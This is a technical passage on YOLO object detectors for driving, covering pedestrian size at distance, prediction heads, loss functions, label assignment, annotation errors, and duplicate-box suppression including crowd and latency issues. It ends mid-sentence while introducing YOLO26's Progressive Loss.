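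YOLOv13 uses a hypergraph to combine the feature maps. An edge in an ordinary graph connects two points, while a hyperedge can connect any number. The network calculates how strongly each cell belongs to each of several learned hyperedges, pools the features of each hyperedge's members, and sends the result back to them. This lets cells on a person's head, legs and bicycle exchange information as one group. YOLOv13 applies this to features from three resolutions and feeds the result back in before, within and after the neck. Lei and colleagues (2025) report that the nano model scores 1.5 mAP points higher than YOLOv12's, but they also changed the convolution blocks, so the hypergraph may not account for the whole gain.

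### A pedestrian at 100 metres

Suppose a car's camera has a focal length of 2,000 pixels and produces images 1,920 pixels wide. An object's size in the image is the focal length times its real size, divided by its distance. A person 1.7 m tall and 0.5 m wide at 100 m therefore covers 2,000 × 1.7 / 100 = 34 pixels by 2,000 × 0.5 / 100 = 10 pixels. Resizing the image to a width of 640 divides both by three, leaving about 11 by 3.3 pixels. On YOLO26's finest map, the person is 1.4 cells tall and 0.4 cells wide. The person may fall between grid points, which can leave an object with no training signal.

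A box this narrow has almost no room for error. If the detector predicts the right size but places the box $d$ pixels too far to one side, the IoU for a box of width $w$ is:

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{w-d}{w+d}=\frac{3.33-1}{3.33+1}\approx 0.54$$

| Distance | Size at 640 width (pixels) | Size in stride-8 cells | IoU after a one-pixel sideways error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 45 × 13 | 5.7 × 1.7 | 0.86 |
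| 50 m | 23 × 6.7 | 2.8 × 0.8 | 0.74 |
| 100 m | 11 × 3.3 | 1.4 × 0.4 | 0.54 |

How far ahead the car must detect someone depends on its speed $v$, its reaction time $t$ and its deceleration $a$:

$$\text{stopping distance}=vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

If the system takes half a second to react and the car brakes at 7 m/s² on a dry road, the car needs 14 + 55 = 69 m to stop from 100 km/h. Detecting a person at 100 m therefore leaves about 1.1 seconds to spare. On a wet road, with braking at 4 m/s², the car needs 110 m, so if it detects the person at 100 m, it would still reach them at about 33 km/h. At 50 km/h on a dry road, the car stops in 21 m, and a person at that distance is about 55 pixels tall even in the resized image. Very small pedestrians are therefore mainly a problem on fast roads.

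The problem is worse for trains. With emergency braking at 1 m/s², a train at 100 km/h needs about 400 m to stop. At that distance, a person would be less than one pixel wide in the resized image and only 2.5 pixels wide in the full camera image, so a train needs a longer lens as well as a better detector.

### Accuracy by object size

COCO counts an object as small if it covers less than 32 × 32 pixels and large if it covers more than 96 × 96. Jocher and colleagues score each group separately. The table compares YOLO26, using NMS, with DEIM, a detection transformer.

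| Model size | YOLO26: small | Medium | Large | DEIM: small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 29.5 | 53.2 | 65.8 | 30.4 | 52.6 | 65.7 |
| m | 36.7 | 57.8 | 68.9 | 35.3 | 56.7 | 69.5 |
| l | 38.4 | 59.5 | 71.1 | 36.9 | 59.6 | 71.8 |
| x | 41.8 | 62.1 | 73.3 | 38.8 | 61.4 | 74.2 |

YOLO26 does better than DEIM on small objects at every model size except the smallest, while DEIM is slightly better on large objects from the medium model upwards. YOLO26 also improves on its predecessor on small objects, where the medium YOLO11 scored 33.4. The RT-DETRv2 figures in the same comparison look unreliable, because its medium and extra-large models have the same small-object score and the same large-object score, although their overall scores differ by 4.4 points.

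These scores are a poor guide to how well a detector finds the pedestrian at 100 m, who covers about 38 pixels in the resized image, because COCO's small objects can cover up to 1,024. They can also understate how useful a detector is for braking. A box one pixel off on that pedestrian passes only the loosest of COCO's ten IoU thresholds, though the error is only 15 cm on the road. For braking, recall at a loose threshold, measured separately for each distance, would be more informative than small-object mAP. Some researchers also weight errors by distance.

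### Giving distant objects more cells

No neck can restore pixels that resizing has removed. One of the three common remedies, an extra stride-4 output, makes the grid finer but does not restore those pixels.

| Setup | Pedestrian at 100 m (pixels) | Size in finest cells | IoU after a one-pixel error | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 wide, finest stride 8 | 11 × 3.3 | 1.4 × 0.4 | 0.54 | none |
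| 1,280 wide | 23 × 6.7 | 2.8 × 0.8 | 0.74 | 4 times the pixels |
| 640 wide, extra stride-4 output | 11 × 3.3 | 2.8 × 0.8 | 0.54 | 4 times the predictions |
| Full-resolution tiles, 640 × 640 | 34 × 10 | 4.3 × 1.3 | 0.82 | about 9 passes |

Higher input resolution has the best evidence. When Jocher and colleagues trained the small YOLO26 from scratch at 1,280 pixels instead of 640, mAP rose from 50.6 to 55.2 on medium objects but only from 63.8 to 64.0 on large ones. Tan and colleagues' EfficientDet-D6 scored 47.9 at 640 pixels and 52.2 at 1,280. Its inference time rose from 34 to 93 milliseconds, or 2.7 times if both figures come from the same graphics card. COCO images are at most 640 pixels wide, so the larger inputs in both experiments enlarged the images without adding detail. Higher input resolution could well help more with a camera that captures images 1,920 pixels wide.

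The extra time depends on the model. Jocher and colleagues ran YOLO26's rotated-box models on 1,024-pixel images and its ordinary models on 640-pixel images, which have 2.56 times fewer pixels. On a T4 GPU, the nano version took 2.8 milliseconds with rotated boxes and 1.7 without, and the extra-large version took 30.5 and 11.8. On a CPU, even the nano version took 2.5 times as long with rotated boxes at the larger size.

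An extra stride-4 output adds a 160 × 160 map, which raises the number of candidate predictions from 8,400 to 34,000. Ultralytics provides such a layout for YOLOv8. The extra output should help most when objects are sharp but only a few pixels wide. But Lin and colleagues found fewer small objects with their finest map alone than with the whole pyramid, which is a reason not to rely only on fine cells. Jocher and colleagues don't report a stride-4 version of YOLO26, so a buyer would have to train one and measure the gain.

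Tiling cuts the full-resolution image into overlapping pieces and runs the detector on each. *Slicing Aided Hyper Inference and Fine-Tuning for Small Object Detection* (Akyon, Altinuc and Temizel, 2022) reports that this raised the average precision of three detectors on aerial images by 5.1 to 6.8 points without retraining. Training on tiles as well brought the total gain to between 12.7 and 14.5 points. Street scenes may benefit less, because they also contain large, nearby objects that a tile would cut in two. The usual solution is to run the detector on the whole resized image too and merge the duplicate boxes.

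If the camera image is 1,080 pixels high, eight overlapping tiles cover it, and running the detector on the whole image as well makes nine passes. Run one after another on a T4, these would take about 23 milliseconds with the small YOLO26. The medium one would take about 42, which is too slow for 30 frames per second. On a fairly flat road, distant people appear near the horizon, so four tiles along the horizon plus the whole image might be enough. That would cut the medium model's time to about 24 milliseconds, but the tiles would have to cover enough height to allow for hills and for the car's nose dipping under braking.

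For this camera, a single full-resolution pass with a small model is probably the first thing to try. The image has about twice as many pixels as a 1,024 × 1,024 input, which the small rotated-box model processes in 4.9 milliseconds, so one pass should take roughly 10 milliseconds. That is less than half the time the same model needs for nine tiles, and it avoids cutting objects at tile edges. The model would need retraining at full resolution, because nearby people would otherwise appear three times larger than in its training data. Tiling makes more sense when the hardware accepts only a fixed input size or lacks the memory for a full image.

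## The prediction head and its training

The head makes one prediction at each grid point, which is the centre of a feature-map cell. For a 640 × 640 image, it makes 6,400 + 1,600 + 400 = 8,400 predictions, regardless of how many objects the image contains.

### What the head outputs

With COCO's 80 classes, each prediction consists of 80 class scores and four distances that define the box, for a total of 84 numbers. The distances are measured in strides from the grid point to the left, top, right and bottom sides of the box. For example, the finest map has a stride of 8 pixels, so the grid point at column 40 and row 50, counting from zero, lies 8 × 40.5 = 324 pixels across and 8 × 50.5 = 404 pixels down. If the head outputs distances of 1.5, 4, 2 and 5, the box runs from 312 to 340 across and from 372 to 444 down, which is about the right shape for a pedestrian.

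Earlier heads were more complicated. YOLOv2 gave each cell several anchor boxes, so one cell could hold objects of different classes. *Self-supervised Robust Object Detectors from Partially Labelled Datasets* (2020) describes such a head, which outputs five numbers plus the class scores for every anchor box. The fifth is an objectness score, which indicates whether there is any object. With three anchor boxes and 80 classes, that makes 255 numbers per cell.

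Anchor boxes limit which objects a detector can learn to detect. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) introduced RetinaNet, which has nine anchor boxes at each position, covering sizes from 32 to 813 pixels. In training, an anchor box had to predict an object if their IoU was at least 0.5, counted as background if the IoU was below 0.4, and was ignored in between. The smallest anchor boxes cover 1,024 square pixels. The pedestrian at 100 m covers about 38 square pixels in the resized image, so the IoU is at most 0.04 and every anchor box around that person would count as background. Smaller anchor boxes would help, but someone has to choose them for each camera and dataset.

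YOLOX and YOLOv8 dropped anchor boxes and make one prediction per grid point. Like RetinaNet, they use separate branches of layers for the class and the box. The two tasks benefit from different features. A face may be enough to identify a person, but the box depends on where the head, feet and elbows end. However, separate branches can give inconsistent results. *TOOD* (Feng, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) shows a detector that labelled something a dining table although its box fitted the pizza on the table better. Duplicate removal keeps the box with the highest score, so it can delete a better-placed one.

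### Low scores for every class

The class branch computes a raw number $z_c$ for each class and converts each one separately with a sigmoid function:

$$p_c=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_c}}$$

Suppose a detector is trained to detect only cars, people and bicycles, and a mattress is lying on the road. If the raw outputs for the three classes are −4, −3 and −5, applying a sigmoid to each gives scores of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.01. A softmax, which forces the scores to add up to 1, would give 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09, and the detector would label the mattress a person with fairly high confidence.

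Sigmoid scores have no such constraint, so the head needs no background class. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the scores to behave more like probabilities, then multiplies $1-p_c$ across all classes to get a background probability. For the mattress, the unadjusted scores would give a background probability of 0.93.

The drawback is that a mattress and an empty stretch of road look the same in the output, since neither produces a score above the cut-off. The objectness score of older YOLO versions does not solve this problem. Its training target was zero wherever annotators had marked nothing, so those detectors also learned to ignore objects outside their class list.

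### Distribution Focal Loss and its removal

YOLOv8 and several later versions predict each side of the box as a probability distribution instead of a single distance. Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized Focal Loss*, introduced this method because shadow, blur and occlusion often make the true edge of an object unclear. For each side, the head outputs 16 numbers, one for each whole distance from 0 to 15 strides. A softmax turns them into probabilities $P(i)$, and the predicted distance $d$ is their weighted average:

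$$d=\sum_{i=0}^{15} i\,P(i)$$

Many distributions give the same average. If a parked car hides a pedestrian's legs, the head might put half the probability on 3 strides, where the visible body ends, and half on 7, where the feet should be. The predicted edge would then be at 5 strides, which matches neither. Distribution Focal Loss (DFL) discourages this by rewarding probability on the two whole numbers nearest the true distance $y$:

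$$\mathrm{DFL}=-\big[(i+1-y)\ln P(i)+(y-i)\ln P(i+1)\big],\qquad i\le y\le i+1$$

For a true distance of 5.3, distribution focal loss (DFL) is lowest when the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to 5 and 0.3 to 6, for a mean of 5.3. On ATSS, another single-stage detector, predicting distributions with DFL raised mAP slightly, from 39.2 to 39.5.

DFL also adds parameters and computation, because the head must output 64 box numbers per grid point instead of 4. Jocher and colleagues report that removing DFL from the nano YOLO11 cuts its parameters from 2.6 to 2.3 million and its computation by a fifth.

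The head also can't place any side of a box more than 15 strides from the grid point. On the coarsest map, which has a stride of 32, that limit is 480 pixels in each direction, so a box can be at most 960 pixels wide. Only a grid point in the middle of the object can produce a box that large. If a lorry fills a 640-pixel image from edge to edge, boxes predicted from grid points in the outer quarter on either side can't reach the far edge. If it fills a 1,280-pixel image, no grid point can produce a box that covers it, and the IoU is at most 0.75. A system that estimates distance from the width of the box would place the lorry a third further away than it is.

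YOLO26 therefore predicts four plain distances. In a first experiment, removing DFL from the small YOLO11 lowered mAP from 47.0 to 46.4. Adding an L1 loss, which penalises the absolute error in each distance, recovered 0.2 points. Jocher and colleagues then trained the small YOLO26 from scratch with and without DFL, keeping the other settings the same.

| Input size (pixels) | Medium objects, with DFL | Without | Large objects, with DFL | Without | Overall gain from removal |
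|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | 50.4 | 50.6 | 62.8 | 63.8 | 0.3 |
| 1,280 | 55.7 | 55.2 | 61.8 | 64.0 | 1.3 |

With DFL, doubling the input size lowered the score on large objects by a point, as expected if their boxes had reached the limit. At 640 pixels, the evidence that removing DFL improves accuracy is weak, because the gain is small and the YOLO11 experiment suggested the opposite. Lower computation and easier conversion for simple chips are better reasons to remove it at that size.

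Removing DFL also discards some information about uncertainty. Li and colleagues observed that the predicted distribution was flat where an object's edge was unclear and sharp where the edge was clear. A braking system could use the distribution's shape to estimate how reliable the lower edge of a partly hidden pedestrian's box is. YOLO26 doesn't provide this information because it predicts a single value for each of the box's four distances.

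### Learning from mostly empty grid points

Training adds up a penalty, called the loss, over all predictions and adjusts the network to reduce it. For a class score, let $p_t$ be the probability that the network gives to the right answer: the score itself if the object is there, and one minus the score if it isn't. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is $-\ln p_t$. Focal loss multiplies it by a factor that shrinks as the answer improves:

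$$\mathrm{FL}(p_t)=-(1-p_t)^{\gamma}\ln p_t$$

Lin and colleagues found that $\gamma=2$ worked best. To see its effect, suppose that training assigns 100 of the 8,400 grid points to pedestrians, and that early on the detector gives a "person" score of 0.3 at those points and 0.1 everywhere else.

| Grid points | Number | Cross-entropy, each | Cross-entropy, total | Focal loss, each | Focal loss, total |
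|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On pedestrians | 100 | 1.20 | 120 | 0.59 | 59 |
| Background | 8,300 | 0.105 | 874 | 0.00105 | 8.7 |

The background accounts for 88% of the loss with cross-entropy, even though the detector already classifies it fairly well, but only 13% with focal loss. The imbalance in RetinaNet was worse, with about 100,000 candidate positions per image and roughly one object example for every thousand background examples.

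Lin and colleagues also started training with scores near 0.01 instead of 0.5. At 0.5, each of the 8,400 × 80 = 672,000 class scores would add 0.69 to an ordinary cross-entropy loss, and nearly all of those scores are for background. At 0.01, each background score adds only 0.01.

Focal loss is one solution to the imbalance, but it isn't necessary. *Residual Objectness for Imbalance Reduction* (2019) reports that RetinaNet reached only 30.2 mAP without focal loss, clearly worse than with it. Adding a separate objectness score and training the class scores only where there was an object gave competitive accuracy without focal loss. YOLOv8 also works without it, using ordinary binary cross-entropy for its class scores.

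The box loss applies only to grid points assigned to an object. A simple version is 1 − IoU, which scales errors to the size of the object. A one-pixel sideways error costs 0.46 on the pedestrian 3.3 pixels wide, but only 0.02 on a box 100 pixels wide. If the predicted box misses the object completely, however, the IoU is zero at any distance, and the loss doesn't show which way to move the box. Generalised IoU fixes this with the smallest box $C$ that encloses both boxes $A$ and $B$:

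$$\mathrm{GIoU}=\mathrm{IoU}-\frac{\text{area}(C)-\text{area}(A\cup B)}{\text{area}(C)}$$

Generalised IoU (GIoU) is −0.6 for two level boxes of the same height, each 10 pixels wide, with a horizontal gap of 30 pixels between them. It rises to −0.2 when the gap shrinks to 5 pixels, so moving the predicted box towards the object reduces the loss even before the boxes overlap. YOLOv8 uses CIoU, a variant of IoU that also penalises the distance between the boxes' centres and any difference in their aspect ratios.

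### Deciding which grid points predict an object

Label assignment is the training rule that decides which grid points must predict which object. Many earlier anchor-free detectors chose points near the object's centre. But the best point for recognising an object may lie elsewhere, and it may not be the best point for placing the box. Feng and colleagues proposed choosing points by how well they do both. For each grid point, their method combines the score $s$ for the correct class with the IoU $u$ between the predicted box and the ground truth:

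$$t=s^{\alpha}\,u^{\beta}$$

With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=6$, a point with a score of 0.8 and an IoU of 0.6 gets $t=0.04$, while a point with a score of 0.5 and an IoU of 0.8 gets $t=0.13$ and ranks higher. The points with the highest values become positive examples for that object, and the rest become background. YOLO26 uses this method but considers only points inside the object's box. Its NMS head takes up to ten points per object, and its one-to-one head takes one.

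Instead of giving every positive point a target score of 1, Feng and colleagues rescale $t$ so that an object's best point gets a target equal to the highest IoU among its points. The score then reflects both the object's class and how well the box fits, which helps duplicate removal keep the best-placed box.

Under this rule, if the best predicted box on the pedestrian at 100 m is one pixel off to the side, its IoU is 0.54 and so is its target score, even if the object is unmistakably a person. A detector trained this way will probably give lower scores to small objects, so a single cut-off of 0.5 would remove distant pedestrians first. A separate cut-off for each range of box sizes may be better.

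### When an object falls between grid points

A grid point must lie inside the box, but a box narrower than the spacing between points may contain none. The pedestrian at 100 m is 3.3 pixels wide, and the points on the finest map are 8 pixels apart, so a column of points falls inside the box in only about 42% of horizontal positions. The box is 11 pixels tall, so it always spans at least one row. Points on the two coarser maps lie between those of the finest and raise the share to about 60%.

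In the remaining positions, the pedestrian has no positive example, and training treats every nearby grid point as background. Training images are randomly shifted and resized, so the same person will land on a grid point at other times. The detector therefore gets contradictory training targets for very similar images.

YOLO26 addresses this with Small-Target-Aware Label Assignment (STAL). When choosing candidate points, STAL treats any width or height below 8 pixels as 16. It still uses the true box to rank the points and compute the box loss. The search area for the pedestrian at 100 m becomes 16 pixels wide and 11 tall, so it always contains at least two points of the finest map. The table shows the average number of such points for the pedestrian and camera used earlier.

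| Distance | Box (pixels) | Positions with a point inside | Average points, ordinary rule | Average points, STAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 45 × 13 | 100% | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| 50 m | 23 × 6.7 | 83% | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| 100 m | 11 × 3.3 | 42% | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| 150 m | 7.6 × 2.2 | 26% | 0.3 | 4.0 |

Because the limit at 8 pixels is sharp, a pedestrian 7.9 pixels wide gets two columns of points, while one 8.1 pixels wide usually gets only one. STAL also fits well with the removal of DFL, because a grid point outside the box needs a negative distance to at least one side, which DFL can't represent.

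The measured gain is modest. Jocher and colleagues tested STAL on a small YOLO11 and also tried other enlarged sizes.

| Assignment | mAP | Small objects |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | 46.6 | 29.0 |
| Enlarge to 8 pixels | 46.6 | 27.7 |
| Enlarge to 16 pixels (STAL's default) | 46.8 | 29.6 |
| Enlarge to 32 pixels | 46.5 | 28.3 |

The loss of 1.3 points at 8 pixels is hard to explain, because that setting only adds candidate points for objects that had few or none. Jocher and colleagues suggest that the adjustment was too weak, but the loss may partly reflect variation between training runs. If so, the 0.6-point gain at 16 pixels could also be due to chance. But most of COCO's small objects are more than 8 pixels wide, so the score could hide a larger benefit for the tiniest ones. Recall on pedestrians less than 8 pixels wide would show whether it does, but the published results don't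 include it.

### Missing and wrong labels

Label assignment relies on human annotators to mark every object. If they miss a pedestrian, all the grid points on that person become background examples. *Self-supervised Robust Object Detectors from Partially Labelled Datasets* describes how a missing label penalises YOLO even when it locates the object correctly.

Focal loss amplifies the effect of annotation errors. Suppose a detector gives a score of 0.9 to a pedestrian whom the annotators missed. With ordinary cross-entropy, the penalty equals the combined penalty for 22 background points scored at 0.1. With focal loss, it equals the combined penalty for about 1,800. Focal loss gives more weight to predictions that disagree with the labels, whether the example is difficult or the label is wrong.

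Penquitt and colleagues measured how common label errors are by paying annotators to label four datasets again. In COCO, the annotators relabelled only the validation images, and in Cityscapes' training images they only added missing objects. Three annotators in turn marked every object they could find, others drew the boxes, and at least eleven voted on each object's class. The table gives the errors in the original labels as a percentage of the number of original labels. Cityscapes and KITTI contain street scenes, while Pascal VOC contains everyday photographs. A box counts as misplaced if its IoU with the new box is between 0.1 and 0.5. The last three columns include only objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class was clear to the annotators.

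| Dataset | Missing | Misplaced | Wrong class | Missing (large, clear) | Misplaced (large, clear) | Wrong class (large, clear) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 44.1% | 21.0% | 0.7% | 7.3% | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| KITTI | 57.4% | 18.1% | 2.6% | 2.4% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Cityscapes | 8.4% | 3.8% | 0.1% | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Pascal VOC | 11.6% | 7.0% | 0.2% | 2.4% | 4.1% | 0.1% |

The first column makes the annotators look more careless than they were. COCO's annotators could draw one box around a crowd, and KITTI's could mark distant areas as "don't care" and leave the objects there unlabelled. Of the 17,371 boxes missing from KITTI's training images, only 4,933 are outside those areas, and only 425 of those belong to objects at least 40 pixels tall. Experts who checked 600 COCO images found that the original labels missed 13.1% of objects. That is much less than the 44.1% suggests, probably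 because of the crowd boxes.

The new labels miss objects too, 6.1% of them in the COCO check and 11.6% in KITTI. Reviewers looked at 3,057 original COCO boxes with no counterpart in the new labels and judged two thirds of them to be real objects.

Missing labels also distort tests, because a correct detection of an unlabelled person counts as a false alarm. On COCO, the large YOLOv8 scored 51.7 mAP with the original labels and 47.8 with the new ones, while RT-DETR fell from 52.4 to 47.2. The two detectors changed places, although Penquitt and colleagues describe the ranking of detectors as largely stable. A lead of less than a point on COCO is therefore weak evidence that one detector is better than another.

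The differences on KITTI are much larger. YOLOv8 trained on the original labels scored 74.7 against those labels and 26.7 against the new ones. Training on the new labels raised the score against the new labels by 27.5 points and lowered the score against the originals by 43.4. Tiny objects can't explain all of this, because the score on large objects also fell, from 77.5 to 41.9. KITTI has no published labelling rules, so the researchers had to write their own, and the old and new labels probably differ in which objects are included and how boxes are drawn. A detector learns these conventions along with the objects. A carmaker that combines datasets should first check that cases such as a seated person or a half-hidden cyclist are labelled the same way in each.

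On Cityscapes and Pascal VOC, where the old and new labels are more alike, retraining on the new labels raised mAP by 0.3 to 1.8 points when evaluated on the new labels. When evaluated on the original labels, mAP rose by less or fell.

Deliberately removing labels tests cause and effect more cleanly. In *Solving Missing-Annotation Object Detection with Background Recalibration Loss* (2020), RetinaNet's accuracy on Pascal VOC dropped significantly as more labels were removed from its training images. *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection* (2018) removed 30% of the labels before training Faster R-CNN. The detector still ranked objects in much the same order, but its scores changed, so many real objects fell below a fixed cut-off. Average precision at a low cut-off would hide this problem, but a braking system with a fixed cut-off would miss people. The study recommends tuning the cut-off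 separately for each class.

Missing labels may harm single-stage detectors more than Faster R-CNN. The second stage of a two-stage detector typically trains on a sample with about three background regions for each object, and that sample may never include a pedestrian the annotators overlooked. YOLO trains on every grid point, including those on the unlabeled pedestrian.

For a fixed annotation budget, it is better to label fewer images completely than more images partially. *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem* (2020) compared two training sets with the same number of labelled objects. Faster R-CNN did better when trained on fewer images with every original label kept than on more images with some labels removed.

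Even complete labels can leave too few examples of rare classes. COCO's validation images contain 11,004 labelled people but only 11 hair driers and 9 toasters. Finding one more toaster raises recall for that class by 11 percentage points, so the score is a poor measure of how well the detector finds toasters. In the KITTI training images that Penquitt and colleagues used, the original labels include 22,923 cars and only 182 seated people. The new labels include 801 seated people, so the original annotators had missed most of them or classified them differently. A common class can also contain rare groups. COCO has no separate class for wheelchair users or people lying on the ground, so a detector can score well on "person" and still detect both groups poorly.

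A detector can help find errors in its own training data. Penquitt and colleagues took the predictions that matched no label and ranked them by confidence. This simple method beat three specialised ones on all four datasets. On COCO, at the best cut-off, 38% of the flagged predictions were real label errors, and the method found 51% of all errors. It can therefore guide human reviewers, but it is not accurate enough to replace them.

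Jocher and colleagues went further and added missing labels automatically. For YOLOE-26, a version of YOLO26 that finds objects from text descriptions, they ran an already trained model on the training images and added its predictions as new labels if they scored above 0.5 and didn't overlap much with an existing box. Retraining with these labels raised the small model's mAP from 29.7 to 31.0 on LVIS, a dataset with many rare classes. But neither method can add a missing label for a person its detector doesn't find, so human annotators still have to find small, dark or partly hidden pedestrians.

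## Removing duplicate boxes: suppression and one-to-one prediction

YOLO26's NMS head trains up to ten grid points to predict each object, and neighbouring points receive almost the same features. A pedestrian in a new image therefore tends to produce several "person" boxes in nearly the same place. Only one can count as correct, so the detector has to remove the rest.

### Greedy suppression

The usual form of non-maximum suppression is a greedy procedure:

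1. Discard every box whose confidence score is below the cut-off.
2. Sort the remaining boxes by score.
3. Move the highest-scoring box to the output list.
4. Delete every remaining box of the same class whose IoU with that box exceeds a threshold.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no boxes remain.

NMS sees only classes, scores and positions, so it can't distinguish a second box on one person from a first box on someone close by. Suppose two people, each in a box 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, stand 10 pixels apart sideways. Their boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 square pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. The detector might output these four boxes:

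| Box | Score | Offset from the first person's box | IoU with that box | Survives at 0.5 | Survives at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.90 | none | 1 | yes | yes |
| Close duplicate | 0.85 | 4 pixels left | 0.82 | no | no |
| Second person | 0.80 | 10 pixels right | 0.60 | no | yes |
| Loose duplicate | 0.45 | 12 pixels left | 0.54 | no | yes |

A threshold of 0.5 misses the second person, while 0.7 finds both people but also keeps the loose duplicate as a false alarm. No threshold works here, because the second person's box overlaps the first person's box more than the duplicate does.

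For two boxes of equal size and width $w$, a threshold $T$ deletes the second if the sideways offset $d$ is too small:

$$d < w\,\frac{1-T}{1+T}$$

If two boxes are the same size and level with each other, suppression removes one when their centres are closer than a third of the box width at an IoU threshold of 0.5, or 18% of the width at 0.7. For people half a metre wide, those limits are 17 and 9 centimetres, so suppression usually keeps both boxes when people appear side by side in the image. It usually keeps both for a child in front of an adult too, because a box half as tall and 60% as wide, lying inside the adult's box, has an IoU of only 0.3 with it. Two adults crossing a road side by side are harder to separate, because an approaching car's camera sees one almost directly behind the other. Braking for one of them will usually protect both, but a system that has to track each person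 separately loses the second.

By default, Ultralytics sets the threshold to 0.5 and the confidence cut-off to 0.25. According to its website, prediction "now defaults to 0.5", which implies that earlier releases used a different value, so it is safer to set the threshold explicitly. An optional setting applies NMS across classes. This can remove a second box that labels a van as a "truck", but it can also remove a rider's box that overlaps the motorcycle's.

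### Misses in crowds

Huang, Ge and colleagues (2020), in *NMS by Representative Region*, calculated how many people NMS would remove from a perfect detector's output. They took the 99,481 people in the validation images of CrowdHuman, a dataset of crowded scenes, and assumed one exact box for each. With a threshold of 0.5, NMS left 90,232 boxes, a loss of 9.3%. With 0.7, the loss was about 1%. Two other studies of the same dataset reported a loss of about 5%, which a threshold between 0.5 and 0.7 would explain.

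The loss would probably be smaller for a detector trained on COCO. CrowdHuman's full-body boxes include the hidden parts of each person, while COCO's boxes enclose only what is visible and so overlap less.

Real detectors miss far more people in crowds than NMS alone can explain. In *Detection in Crowded Scenes* (2020), a two-stage detector with a confidence cut-off of 0.7 found 54.4% of the people in crowds in the CrowdHuman dataset. Letting each candidate region predict several people raised this to 63.3%. With the same change on CityPersons, a dataset of street scenes, the detector found 96 of the 108 people in crowds, up from 64.

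Soft-NMS lowers the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them, to avoid losing real people. In its linear form, it multiplies a box's score by 1 − IoU whenever the IoU exceeds the threshold. In the example above, with a threshold of 0.5, the second person's score falls from 0.80 to 0.32, while the duplicates fall to 0.15 and 0.21. A score cut-off of 0.25 then keeps the second person and removes both duplicates, but a cut-off of 0.5 loses the second person again. This is why Soft-NMS found no more people than ordinary NMS in *Detection in Crowded Scenes*, where the cut-off was high.

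Adaptive NMS predicts how crowded each part of the image is and raises the threshold in crowded parts. Huang and colleagues object that crowd density is hard to estimate, and that predicted boxes can overlap more or less than the true ones. Their method predicts two boxes per person, one for the full body and one for the visible part, and compares only the visible parts. In one of their examples, two people's full boxes have an IoU of 0.63 but their visible boxes only 0.18. Switching the same network from ordinary NMS to this method raised recall from 88.6% to 93.3%. However, annotators must draw both boxes for every person in the training images.

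Some variants aim for speed, such as Fast-NMS in Ultralytics' software. It checks all pairs of boxes at once and deletes any box that overlaps a higher-scoring one, even if that one is itself due for deletion. Suppose a third person stands 10 pixels beyond the second, with a lower score. Greedy NMS at 0.5 deletes the second person's box and keeps the third's, whose IoU with the first is only 0.33. Fast-NMS deletes the third box as well, because it overlaps the second.

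### Delays in busy scenes

In the worst case, NMS compares every pair of candidates. A hundred candidates make 4,950 pairs, and 2,000 make about two million. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) describes an implementation in which the graphics card sorts and compares the boxes but the main processor deletes them, so data for every candidate must move between the two. Above a certain number of candidates, the run time grows with the square of the candidate count. A packed station platform can therefore delay the output just when there are the most people to detect. Lowering the confidence cut-off to catch more of them also adds candidates.

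Manipulated images can exploit this. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports one attack that raised the number of candidates in the small YOLOv5 from 101 to about 19,000, and another that increased the processing time for a single image tenfold. If a detector normally takes 10 milliseconds, a tenfold slowdown means that a car at 100 km/h travels 2.8 metres instead of 0.3 before the boxes arrive. Some of these images leave the real detections intact, so a monitor has to measure run time as well as accuracy to detect the attack.

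Capping the number of candidates limits the delay. If NMS accepts only the 1,000 highest-scoring boxes, it compares at most about 500,000 pairs. However, high-scoring false candidates can then push a distant pedestrian with a low score off the list, so the detector misses the pedestrian instead of responding late. If NMS has a time limit and reaches it, the system should report a fault, because an unfinished list of boxes can look like an empty road.

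The survey also calls for NMS that always takes the same time, partly because variable timing can leak information to an attacker. *Can't Slow me Down* instead proposes training detectors to resist such images.

### Training a head to output one box

Training a one-to-one head means favouring one of several nearly identical grid points. In *What Makes for End-to-End Object Detection?* (2020), Sun, Jiang and colleagues first trained RetinaNet, CenterNet and FCOS, another single-stage detector without anchor boxes, with one positive example per object. They chose it by location alone, for instance the grid point nearest the centre of the object's box. The detectors still produced duplicates. The researchers then also used the current class score and predicted box to choose the example. The table gives mAP on COCO.

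| Detector | Location only, no NMS | Location only, with NMS | Score and predicted box, no NMS | Score and predicted box, with NMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 33.6 | 36.8 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| CenterNet | 23.4 | 32.0 | 34.9 | 34.8 |
| FCOS | 34.9 | 37.7 | 38.9 | 38.9 |

With the second rule, NMS made almost no difference. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the gap between an object's best and second-best scores. The central point can be a poor choice, such as a patch of background beside a giraffe's neck. Training then lowers the scores of better points nearby, which leaves all the scores low and close together, so no cut-off can separate the best box from its duplicates. If training instead raises the score of the point that already has the best prediction, the gap widens.

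One-to-one assignment gives the network few positive examples to learn from. Ten pedestrians provide 10 positive points, compared with up to 100 under the ordinary rule. YOLOv10 therefore trains two heads on the same backbone and neck. The one-to-many head learns from several points per object, and the one-to-one head learns from a single point. Only the one-to-one head runs after training.

The YOLOv10 paper calls this scheme consistent dual assignments because both heads rank grid points by the same combination of class score and IoU. The point assigned to the one-to-one head is therefore likely to rank highly for the other head too, and training the two heads adjusts the shared features in similar directions. YOLO26 uses the same scheme, except that its one-to-one assignment first shortlists seven points and then keeps the best.

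YOLOv10 gives both heads equal weight throughout training. Jocher and colleagues argue that this leaves the one-to-one head under-trained, so YOLO26 uses Progressive Loss, which shifts the weight towards it:

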